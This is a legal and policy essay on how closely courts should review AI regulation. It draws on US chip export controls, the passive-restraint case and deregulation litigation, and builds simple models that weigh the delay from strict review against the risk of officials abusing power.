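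The government was similarly abrupt with the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the earlier limits, but in April 2025 officials told the company it needed a license to sell the chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Three months later the administration reversed itself, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

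The bureau then changed its policy on the H200 through a published rule, replacing a presumption that it would refuse a license with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory and safeguards against remote access. The government's share this time was a 25 percent tariff.

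China then slowed the trade that Washington had permitted. In July 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licenses (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter, and had left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

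Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company could not buy the best chips without a license, but it could rent time on them in another country. The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes this gap by requiring a license to supply chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau cites, among other reasons, the use of advanced models to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

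Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The bureau set this compute threshold without first taking public comments, and data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. A civilian AI regulator that set a threshold this way would probably lose in court.

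### Whether speed served safety

Acting quickly helped once officials had decided what to do. During a long comment period, Chinese companies would have learned which data centers they were about to lose and had time to make other arrangements. The bureau can also lower its threshold quickly if 760 chips become enough to train a dangerous model. By contrast, the diffusion rule gave companies four months to prepare, which was long enough for a new administration to abandon it.

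But officials took far longer to decide than to act. Six unnamed sources cited by Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop* said that President Trump had approved action in May, in August and again on November 5 against companies suspected of diverting chips, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled each time. A department spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

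Some of the delay is documented. The Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that his department and several others had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia's chips to China. He said Commerce "has the pen". The announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release.

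The rule came out four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. The Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). An exemption from judicial review therefore shortened the last stage of rulemaking but did not reduce the political delay.

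Officials dropped the diffusion rule informally, which also created a gap. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used the non-enforcement policy to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The number of chips they obtained is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that a separate license requirement from 2023 still covered those subsidiaries. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the diffusion rule.

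The clarification came more than a year after the announcement that caused the confusion. A formal repeal would have had to specify which provisions ended, and exporters commenting on a proposal would have had good reason to ask about subsidiaries. That might also have taken a year, but the 2023 requirement would have stayed clearly in force meanwhile. The replacement rule officials promised was also slow to appear. A draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system without explanation, according to 3DTested, which cites Reuters.

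The November rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable." A data center operator that relied on the old ambiguity could face penalties and would have few ways to challenge the bureau's reading before they were imposed. The rule also removes the diffusion rule's control on model weights. The bureau had never enforced that control, so the repeal changed little in practice, but an agency subject to ordinary review would have had to explain why the risk behind the control no longer needed a rule.

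The H20 is the clearest case of a missing explanation. Officials stopped sales of the chip because it might end up in Chinese supercomputers. When they allowed sales again, they cited trade negotiations and keeping Chinese developers reliant on American technology, and they published no finding that the supercomputer risk had gone away. They may have had a good reason. Nvidia had argued that a ban would only speed up China's own chip industry, and reasonable people disagree about whether that risk is greater than the risk of selling the chips. But nobody outside the government could check whether officials had compared the two.

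### Favouritism or ordinary bargaining

The payments look bad because they do not reduce the risk. If selling a chip endangers national security, giving the Treasury 15 percent of the price does not make the chip less useful to a foreign army. A regulator that earns money from each approval also has a reason to approve. The H20 arrangement was legally doubtful as well, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the department to charge fees for license applications. The H200 arrangement was designed more carefully. It required the chips to enter the United States for testing, so the government could collect an import tariff.

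Neither deal by itself shows favouritism. AMD accepted the same H20 terms as Nvidia, the H200 rule covers a class of chips regardless of who makes them, and the money went to the government, not to officials. Nvidia also lost heavily from the April 2025 restriction, which would be odd if the government were protecting it. Lobbying for looser controls is legal and common. The deals look more like sales of exemptions than favouritism, although a small chipmaker without access to the President might not have been able to negotiate an exemption.

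A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026) says that Commerce opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the inquiry. Neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed when they issued the statement, though they cited 17 people charged in other chip smuggling cases.

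Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects the allegations, most of which come from unnamed officials quoted in the New York Times. According to one of them, Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the investigators in August 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had given permission. The investigators declined to meet, and within hours of seeing the emails Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". The tracker records no payment to any official. It also quotes President Trump as saying of Lutnick and the controls, "He might have delayed it."

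*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) mentions Lutnick's reportedly close relationship with Huang. That relationship could explain the delay, but so could a sincere belief that the controls would start a trade war, which is the reason Lutnick is said to have given the President. A comparison with how quickly the department restricted other suspected smugglers would be better evidence than the relationship.

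Lifting the exemption from judicial review would have done little to settle this. Nvidia could have used ordinary review to fight the April 2025 restriction. But it had no reason to challenge the permission that followed, and a member of the public who thought the sales dangerous could not have shown a personal injury. Congress has provided more oversight. The leading Democrats on two committees opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*, and Republican committee chairs had already invited Huang to a closed briefing.

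### The passive-restraint rule

*State Farm* arose from a reversal as sudden as any in the chip controls, but somebody could sue over it. In 1977 the Carter administration required passive restraints in new cars, starting with large 1982 models. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and seatbelts that close automatically. NHTSA, the car safety agency, expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

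The Reagan administration took office in January 1981, when the car industry was in deep trouble. It postponed the requirement by a year, then cancelled it in October. The agency had once expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in 99 percent of them. Most of these belts could easily be detached and left that way. The agency concluded that the rule might not raise seatbelt use much and would cost about $1 billion.

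Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to explain why it did not require airbags, an obvious alternative if detachable belts were the problem. Five justices also faulted the agency for simply assuming that people would treat automatic belts like ordinary ones. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody disconnects it.

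The car manufacturers' trade association, which defended the cancellation, argued that cancelling a rule was like declining to write one, a decision courts hardly review. The Court disagreed because Congress had used the same words for issuing and revoking car safety standards, and it held that an agency must give reasons for revoking one. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three others, added that a new President's different philosophy is a perfectly reasonable ground for reconsidering a rule, provided the agency stays within the law and the evidence. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court confirmed that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. Those reasons must be more detailed if the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier factual findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

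The Court sent the matter back rather than requiring airbags itself. In July 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new rule that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seatbelt laws, but too few did. Drivers therefore got the protection about five years later than the 1977 rule had required. Without the lawsuit, they might have waited until Congress required airbags, which it did in 1991.

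### Deregulation in court

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University, tracked roughly 250 challenges to the first Trump administration's regulatory actions and counted nearly 80 percent as losses for the government. Earlier administrations had typically won about 70 percent of comparable cases. Many of the Trump administration's losses came early, when agencies tried to suspend rules without following the usual steps. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), for instance, the D.C. Circuit blocked a 90-day suspension of methane leak limits that the EPA was reconsidering.

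The count has several limits. It gives a major climate rule and a short postponement equal weight. The institute also counts an agency as unsuccessful if the agency withdrew its action after a lawsuit, even though it may have done so for other reasons. Opponents choose which repeals to challenge, so the rate provides little evidence about repeals that nobody contested. The institute also filed briefs against several of the administration's policies. The 70 percent benchmark comes from older studies of ordinary agency decisions, few of which were repeals. Agencies that lost could often try again, although a new administration ended many of those attempts in 2021.

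The gap is too large to dismiss, even with generous allowance for these problems, but it may reflect haste rather than judges' hostility to deregulation as such. An administration in a hurry skips steps, and Carrigan and Mills found that rules made faster fare worse in court whatever their aim.

The early injunctions against the second Trump administration and its success in emergency cases at the Supreme Court are a poor guide to how its repeals will fare in court. Few of the main repeals had reached a final rule by the summer of 2025, let alone a judgment.

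In April 2025, President Trump tried to avoid the delay. In a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he told agencies to look for rules that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Ohio*, and to repeal them without notice and comment where they could. The memorandum relied on the "good cause" exception, on the theory that comments are unnecessary when a rule is plainly illegal. But lawyers rarely agree that a rule is plainly illegal, and *Loper Bright* had left earlier rulings under *Chevron* in place.

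The results were modest at first. In May 2025 the Energy Department announced 47 deregulatory actions. It used "direct final" rules for some of them, which take effect without a prior proposal unless somebody files a serious objection. Opponents objected, and the department postponed several. The EPA published a proposal, held hearings and took comments in the ordinary way for its most important repeal, that of the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Officials who were eager to move fast seem to have decided that a large repeal needed a record that could survive in court. Critics of close review describe the same caution in agencies writing safety rules, but here it slowed the removal of environmental protections.

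### Delay in both directions

A simple model shows what equal delays do to a contested safety rule. Suppose one party wants the rule and the other does not, and they alternate in office every four years. The first government needs *a* years to adopt the rule and the second needs *r* years to repeal it. If both take less than four years, then over eight years the rule is in force for

4 + *r* − *a* years.

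| Time to adopt | Time to repeal | Years in force out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 |
| 2 years | 3 months | 2.25 |
| 3 months | 2 years | 5.75 |

Review that delays adoption and repeal equally protects the public for the same length of time, but later. If the harm a rule prevents doubled every year because AI models became more dangerous, protection from year 2 to year 6 would prevent more than three times as much harm as protection from year 0.25 to year 4.25, assuming the rule still worked on the later models. But if the worst danger comes in the first two years, or an early accident cannot be undone, later protection would not make up for the delay.

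The equality in the table's second row is also hard to achieve in practice. A government that dislikes a safety rule can stop enforcing it, as the Trump administration did with the diffusion rule, and courts seldom review such a decision. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, which bars courts from reviewing the cancellation and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. Congress used the Act 16 times during the first Trump administration. A rule adopted near the end of a presidency is therefore much easier to remove than it was to write, which puts it closer to the third row.

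Compliance spending can weaken a developer's interest in repeal. Once it has built a testing laboratory and hired staff, it saves less if the rule is repealed and may prefer that its rivals bear the same costs. Such investments also make more sense when rules are durable. A data center operator has little reason to spend heavily on complying with a chip control that may disappear in three months.

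Judicial review improves safety most when a sound rule already exists, the hazard persists, and a new government wants to drop the rule without new evidence. The passive-restraint rule met these conditions. American AI regulation in 2026 mostly does not, because no federal statute yet requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. Close review would at first only delay the imagined regulator's testing rule, and would protect it only after the regulator adopted it.

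The same protection is harmful when the rule is bad. If a compute threshold no longer covered the leading models, an agency that wanted to replace it would have to build a new record and answer new objections, just as it would if it wanted to abolish the threshold. Established developers might defend an outdated test because they already pass it and a newcomer does not. A court would be right to ask for reasons in either case, but the old rule would stay in force while the court waited for them.

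## Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of abuse

Close review slows sound rules as well as abusive ones, so its value depends on how the harm from delaying sound rules compares with the harm from abusive ones. Writers on government power disagree about which harm to fear more, and some think it is a mistake to try to eliminate either.

### How much abuse to tolerate

In *Optimal Abuse of Power*, Vermeule (2015) argues that a government should accept some abuse of power because trying to prevent all of it would interfere with its other goals. Preventing abuse takes inspectors, prosecutors and judges, who cost money and may misuse their own powers. Private companies also abuse power, and an agency strong enough to stop them will sometimes abuse its own. His example is *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), in which cement producers accused of fixing prices objected that the Federal Trade Commission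 had investigated their industry before judging it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because no other agency could have heard it if the commissioners had stepped aside.

His remaining reason, which bears most directly on AI, is that the economy and technology change much faster than they did in the eighteenth century, and the faster they change, the more a country gains by loosening the constraints on its officials. He thinks this explains why *FCC v. Fox* did not require agencies to prove each new policy better than the old one, because companies would have used that requirement to delay every change.

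This argument assumes that faster change increases the harm from delay more than the harm from abuse. AI may increase both, since officials who control very capable systems have more to gain from misusing their position. Vermeule also doubts that ossification is a real problem, citing the Yackees and O'Connell. If he is right, relaxing judicial review would save little time while allowing more abuse.

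Others hold that a constitution should guard against abuse before anything else. Vermeule rejects this "precautionary" view but describes it fairly in *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style* (2013). On this view, once an abuse has happened it may be too late to respond, and in the extreme case the people responsible can prevent anyone from correcting it. Vermeule's chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism* traces the idea to David Hume, who advised designers of governments to assume that every man is a knave, and to Brutus, a pamphleteer who opposed the US Constitution. Brutus thought the people should never give their rulers a power whose use could injure them, however unlikely the injury.

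*A Fox in the Hedges*, a critical review of Vermeule's book on the subject, objects that trading risks off against each other is a poor policy if the growth of executive power threatens the constitutional system. It adds that Vermeule doesn't make clear how much weight each risk should get.

Some AI safety researchers make the same argument about timing, but apply it to rules that do not yet exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. The paper counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if the system could cause catastrophic harm directly, help build another that could, or be modified into one that could. Models that can automate AI research are a particular worry because running them might speed up progress without another large training run. A rule on training adopted a year late might then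 restrain very little.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can show what these positions disagree about. It has five inputs:

- *H* is the harm per month while a needed rule is missing.
- *d* is the number of extra months that strict review adds.
- *p* is the chance that officials commit a serious abuse in the period.
- *q* is the extra chance that strict review, compared with light review, stops the abuse.
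- *A* is the loss if nobody stops it.

Strict review is worth having when

*p* × *q* × *A* > *H* × *d*.

If, purely for illustration, *d* is 12 months, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, then *A* must exceed 12 / (0.2 × 0.3) = 200 times *H*. The abuse would have to do as much harm as going without the rule for nearly 17 years.

If the lack of a hacking test cost the public $10 million a month, strict review would be worthwhile only if the abuse cost more than $2 billion. A cost that high is conceivable, since Anthropic expected the government's full measures against it to cost billions in 2026. But if the missing test allowed attacks that cost $1 billion a month, the abuse would have to cost more than $200 billion.

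The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value that favours strict review | *A* must exceed | Value that favours light review | *A* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 3 months | 50 *H* | 36 months | 600 *H* |
| *p* | 0.5 | 80 *H* | 0.02 | 2,000 *H* |
| *q* | 0.6 | 100 *H* | 0.03 | 2,000 *H* |

Each of these changes moves the result by a factor of 12 to 25. The ratio of *A* to *H* usually determines the result because it can vary far more. An abuse might cost a start-up a few months of sales or end a country's free elections, and a missing rule might allow a nuisance or a great many deaths. Two people who agree about how courts behave can still disagree about judicial review because one is thinking of hackers shutting down hospitals and the other of a president who controls the best models.

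The exception is *d*, the delay that strict review causes, because it can be zero. If there is no delay, even a small chance of stopping a small abuse justifies strict review. The studies of rulemaking speed are consistent with a delay of anywhere from almost nothing to a year or more.

*H* is also easy to exaggerate, because it should include only the harm that the rule would have prevented. If developers would run the hacking test anyway, or if the test does not predict attacks, *H* is close to zero however dangerous the models are. A premature rule that locked in a bad test could even make *H* negative, and delaying it would then be a benefit.

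### When neither loss can be undone

Both camps say that their preferred danger is irreversible, which seems to make *H* and *A* enormous and the comparison useless. But suppose the only losses that matter are permanent catastrophes, and that all of them are equally bad. Let *r* be the monthly chance that the missing rule allows one, and *s* the chance that an abuse leads to one if nobody stops it. The size of the catastrophe then appears on both sides and cancels, so strict review pays when

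*p* × *q* × *s* > *r* × *d*.

With the original values of *p*, *q* and *d*, strict review is worthwhile only if *s* is more than 200 times *r*. If the missing rule adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each month, an unstopped abuse must have more than a 2 percent chance of ending in one. If the monthly chance is 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to 20 percent. At 1 in 200 or above, strict review can't be worthwhile, because *s* would have to be greater than 1.

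Brutus's rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome cannot choose between two policies that could both end in catastrophe. In Virginia's debate on the Constitution, Henry Lee complained that its opponents kept raising possibilities without considering probabilities. When both sides can point to a permanent loss, the only way to choose between them is to compare how likely each loss is.

There are no reliable estimates of *r* or *s*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that concentrated control of AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse once established. That would make *s* high for a leader already close to such control, but an official who wrongly blocks one model is many steps away from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentration is not by itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the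 available means of correction would fail. Courts are one of those means, so weakening them could raise *s* as well as lower *q*.

The same demand applies to *r*. A year's delay is irreversible if a developer publishes dangerous weights in the meantime, but not if the model runs on the developer's own servers and officials can still order it switched off. Some of the danger from concentrated power also belongs in *r*, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that control will gather in companies as well as in states. If the delayed rule would have stopped a company from gaining such control, strict review contributed to the concentration of power that its defenders fear.

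### The largest abuses are the hardest to stop

The model uses one value of *q* for every abuse, which makes strict review look better than it should. *Precautionary Constitutionalism* describes the views of Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar who fears a presidential or military coup in the United States. Ackerman has little faith in courts because he thinks they wait too long to intervene. He prefers new institutions, including a rule that increasingly large majorities in Congress must approve a president's emergency powers. If he is right about courts, *q* falls as *A* rises.

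Suppose there is a 0.19 chance of ordinary retaliation that would cost 50 *H*, and strict review has an extra 0.3 chance of stopping it. There is also a 0.01 chance of an attempt to seize power that would cost 20,000 *H*, and the extra chance of stopping that is only 0.03. The benefit of strict review is

0.19 × 0.3 × 50 *H* + 0.01 × 0.03 × 20,000 *H* ≈ 9 *H*,

which is less than the 12 *H* that a year's delay costs. Someone who averaged the two losses and used a *q* of 0.3 for both would have put the benefit at about 63 *H* and reached the opposite conclusion.

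However, a court may be able to stop an early order that looks routine even if it could not stop a coup, so the relevant *q* is the one for the early order. But judges would have to treat a minor order as seriously as what it might lead to, and they usually have no way of knowing what that is.

### What judges learn from an agency's reasons

Whether strict review catches abuse depends on what judges can learn from a technical record. In *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, Stephenson (2006) assumes for the sake of argument that judges understand none of it. He argues that they can still see how much work the agency put into the record and infer from that how much it wanted the rule.

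In his example, a workplace safety rule will save somewhere between 0 and 20 lives, with every number equally likely. The agency knows the true number and wants the rule if it saves at least 12. The court doesn't know the number, and thinks the rule is worthwhile only if it saves at least 18. When the agency issues the rule, the court can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, and would strike it down. Now suppose the record clearly took so much work that the agency would have done it only for a rule that saved at least 16 lives, 4 more than its original minimum. The court can then infer that the rule saves between 16 and 20 lives, or 18 on average, so it upholds the rule.

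The drawback is that the agency never issues rules that would save between 12 and 16 lives. Stephenson suggests that this is what critics call ossification, and that it may be exactly what hard look review is meant to do. If so, *H* should be smaller than critics assume, because the missing rules are the ones the agency valued least. But they are a real loss if the agency's threshold of 12 lives was right and the court's threshold of 18 was too high.

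Stephenson acknowledges that his model leaves out rules that become less valuable the longer an agency spends building the record. He thinks his argument still holds as long as a better record indicates a better rule. A test for this year's AI models may not meet that condition if justifying it takes two years.

The signal also works only because good records are hard to produce. Stephenson predicts that an agency that gets better at producing them will benefit only until judges notice and begin to expect more. If a regulator could use AI to write a thousand careful pages overnight, judges could infer little about its priorities from their length, and would have to understand the contents or ask for something harder to produce.

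A court also cannot tell why officials wanted a decision by looking at how much effort they put into the record. Stephenson's argument holds only if the agency and the court share at least some goals. An official determined to punish a critic may gladly do the work of compiling a thorough record, so requiring that work discourages half-hearted abuse more than determined abuse.

*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models an agency that can improve a rule through work the court sees, such as replies to comments, and work it does not see, such as informal consultation. The court can only accept or reject the result. A demanding court makes the agency work harder overall and improves the rule, but staff do too much of the visible work and too little of the rest. An AI regulator might assign engineers to reply to commenters when they would have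 learned more by trying to cheat the regulator's hacking test. This misdirected effort can also make a rule take so much work that the agency abandons it, even though both agency and court would have preferred an efficiently prepared version to no rule.

Whether the public gains depends on what is wrong with the agency. If officials share the public's goals but are lazy, strict review makes them work harder and improves the rule, as long as it doesn't lead them to give up. The result is different if they work hard but have drifted towards other goals, perhaps those of an industry. Let *V* be the value to the public of leaving things as they are, and *C* the cost of the agency's work. A court that shares the public's goals approves the rule once its value reaches *V*, but the public also pays for the work, so it ends up with

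*V* − *C*,

which is less than *V*. In this case, strict review helps the public only when it stops the rule altogether.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson warn that their model fits less well when an agency mainly pursues goals the court finds objectionable, as in deliberate abuse. Their result still suggests that a court facing abuse must be willing to block the agency's decision. In the Anthropic dispute, a longer risk assessment would not have changed the reason for the decision.

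### Honest mistakes, evasion and changes of government

Strict review can also catch honest mistakes, and the model should count that benefit. Suppose a rule has an even chance of containing an error that would do 40 *H* of harm, and strict review adds 0.2 to the chance of catching it. Strict review then prevents an expected 4 *H* of harm, so the harm from abuse has to exceed only (12 − 4) / 0.06 ≈ 133 *H*. But judges make mistakes too. If strict review adds a 10 percent chance that a court cancels a sound rule for 18 months, the expected delay grows by 1.8 months and the threshold rises to about 163 *H*.

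Officials who expect strict review may move to methods that courts rarely see. Stephenson mentions this possibility but does not model it. If half of all abuse took the form of private requests that strict review could not stop, *q* would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the original threshold would double to 400 *H*.

The chance of abuse, *p*, depends mostly on who holds office. Hume's advice amounts to setting *p* at 1, which makes the threshold 40 *H*. According to Harvard Law School's account of Vermeule's book, the precautionary view similarly means acting as if officials were certain to abuse any power they could. An article from the Hoover Institution gives a less dramatic reason to think *p* is high, arguing that defenders of federal agencies overlook how often those agencies act irrationally or discriminate. If such abuses are common but small, *p* rises and *A* falls.

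Congress sets a standard of review for decades and can't know who will run the agency. Suppose half of future governments have a 2 percent chance of committing a serious abuse and the other half have a 60 percent chance. The average is 31 percent, which gives a threshold of about 129 *H*. If the more abusive governments would never have written the safety rule, strict review delays it only half the time, and the threshold falls to about 65 *H*. That assumption may be wrong, because a government could want strict safety rules and also want to use them against its critics.

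Strict review might even raise *p*. According to *A Fox in the Hedges*, Vermeule suggests that a government with too many internal checks could become so gridlocked that the public demands a leader who will ignore those checks. He concedes the possibility is remote. It could happen if, for example, a serious AI accident occurred during a long lawsuit over a safety rule.

### Orders against one developer and rules for all

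The inputs differ greatly between a targeted order and a general rule. Suppose the AI regulator refuses to let a developer release a model, and the refusal stays in force while the developer sues. The public is protected throughout the case, so the only delay from strict review is the time officials need to write proper reasons. If that takes a week, *d* is about 0.25.

| | Order that stays in force during the suit | General rule |
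|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0.25 months | 12 months |
| *p* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *q* | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| *A* must exceed | about 4 *H* | 2,000 *H* |

An innocent developer loses sales while the order stays in force. If half of that loss has already happened when the court rules, review can prevent only the other half, and the threshold rises to about 8 *H*. The threshold rises further if courts often suspend orders. A one in four chance of a six-month suspension adds 1.5 months to *d* and raises the threshold to about 29 *H*, or much higher if the developer could use those months to publish model weights, which nobody can recall.

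With a general rule, the agency does most of the work of preparing for judicial review before the rule protects anyone, so *d* may be long. A rule that binds every large developer is a clumsy way to punish one of them, so *q* is probably small. Officials could use such a rule to protect established firms, but courts are poorly placed to detect that. The abuse would have to do 2,000 *H* of harm, as much as going without the rule for about 167 years.

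The contrast is weaker if officials write a general rule with one target in mind, for instance by setting a compute threshold that only one developer exceeds. A court could notice that more easily, so *q* would be higher. *H* also differs between the columns, because a missing general rule leaves every model unchecked, while a missing order leaves only one. The absolute gap between 4 *H* and 2,000 *H* is therefore even larger than it looks.

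Vermeule quotes the political theorist Jon Elster's doubt that anyone can work out the best compromise between such values. Vermeule replies that people can sometimes tell that a change is an improvement without knowing what the best compromise is. The gap between 4 and 2,000 is so wide that large errors in the inputs would not close it. Nobody could use the same arithmetic to decide whether judges should read the record of a general rule slightly more or less closely than they do now.

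## Fitting the intensity of review to the kind of decision

If strict review delays an order against one developer only a little but delays a general rule a great deal, courts could review the order strictly and the rule less so. That would keep much of the protection against abuse with little delay. But it requires a distinction that a judge can apply at the start of a case and that officials can't evade just by changing the form of a decision.

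### Orders against one firm and rules for all

American law has long used this line to decide who gets a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing before being charged for paving their street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing each owner. A measure that affects everyone meets political resistance, but a firm singled out by a decision may have no recourse except the courts.

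The hard case is a general rule written so that it applies to only one firm. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise those figures by regulation. Raising the spending threshold to $40 billion might leave only one disfavoured developer under those duties, and a smaller increase might exempt one ally, in both cases without naming any firm.

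The number of firms a rule covers proves little to a judge in such a small industry, because the first developer to cross any new compute threshold will be alone above it for a while, even if the regulator set it honestly. A judge would learn more by asking whether the agency's reason explains where the line falls. Under the July bill, the thresholds should cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, so a court could ask why $41 billion in spending is dangerous and $39 billion is not. An honest regulator could probably answer in a few pages. If judges were strict about that point alone, and only when a rule covered or exempted one or two firms, the extra delay should last only weeks.

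Officials can also use individual orders in place of a general rule. Five identical orders to five developers, for example, would work like a rule that nobody had a chance to comment on. Strict review of each order is easier to justify in that case, because the agency has skipped the procedure that would otherwise have exposed its reasoning.

### Legal authority and technical forecasts

The present Supreme Court prefers a different line, reviewing what a statute means strictly and scientific predictions leniently. The July bill is a good test of this. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving somebody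 "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing a cyber weapon.

Suppose the Secretary blocks a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, and the developer replies that anyone can download a foreign model that gives the same help. Whether the two models are equally helpful is a technical question on which a court should mostly trust the agency. Whether help from another AI model counts as "publicly available" is a legal question that a judge could settle without knowing anything about power grids, and it could decide the case before anyone compared the models. Another clause excludes information that people can find "from a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival model doesn't count. But that clause covers information, while the "publicly available" clause covers assistance.

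So the line can work, but it gives little protection against deliberate abuse. An official who wants to punish a critic can predict that the critic's next model will be dangerous, without claiming any doubtful legal power. Courts are most reluctant to question that kind of judgment.

The July bill partly addresses this problem. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, he must apply them to the model before making a final finding and attach the results. A court could then check whether he followed his own test, which is much easier than deciding whether the test is good. However, the bill does not require him to publish any methods, and he may issue a provisional order without applying those he has published. Requiring him to publish methods first would make lenient review of forecasts much safer.

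### Temporary and permanent measures

Courts could also review short measures leniently and become stricter each time an agency extends them. A mistaken order that lasts a week does less damage than one that lasts a year, and the agency has had time to collect better evidence before it seeks a renewal.

The July bill uses this idea. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts as they then stand. But the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model off the market for

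45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days.

How carefully a judge reads the record should depend more on what the losing side could recover if the decision turned out to be wrong than on how long the measure lasts. Even a 45-day measure can make a developer lose its lead, and suspending a safety order for a single afternoon can do permanent damage if the developer publishes the model's weights. Suspending an order would be less dangerous to the public if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off again.

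Of these distinctions, the one between orders and rules matches the risk of abuse most closely, because most of the abuses courts are good at detecting have an identifiable target. Whether a decision can be undone matters more for deciding if an order stays in force during the suit. The distinction between law and forecasts is useful mainly for general rules, where a hidden motive is less likely.

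### Saving time without reading less carefully

Congress can also reduce the disruption from lawsuits without changing how closely judges examine a decision, for example by setting deadlines to sue. The Clean Air Act generally gives challengers 60 days to sue over a rule and sends challenges to national rules straight to the D.C. Circuit. A similar clause in an AI statute would stop new companies from using *Corner Post* to challenge old rules. This would disadvantage newcomers, who would lose the chance to object to a test that incumbents had helped to design. They could still ask the agency to revise the rule and sue if it refused, but courts usually review refusals leniently.

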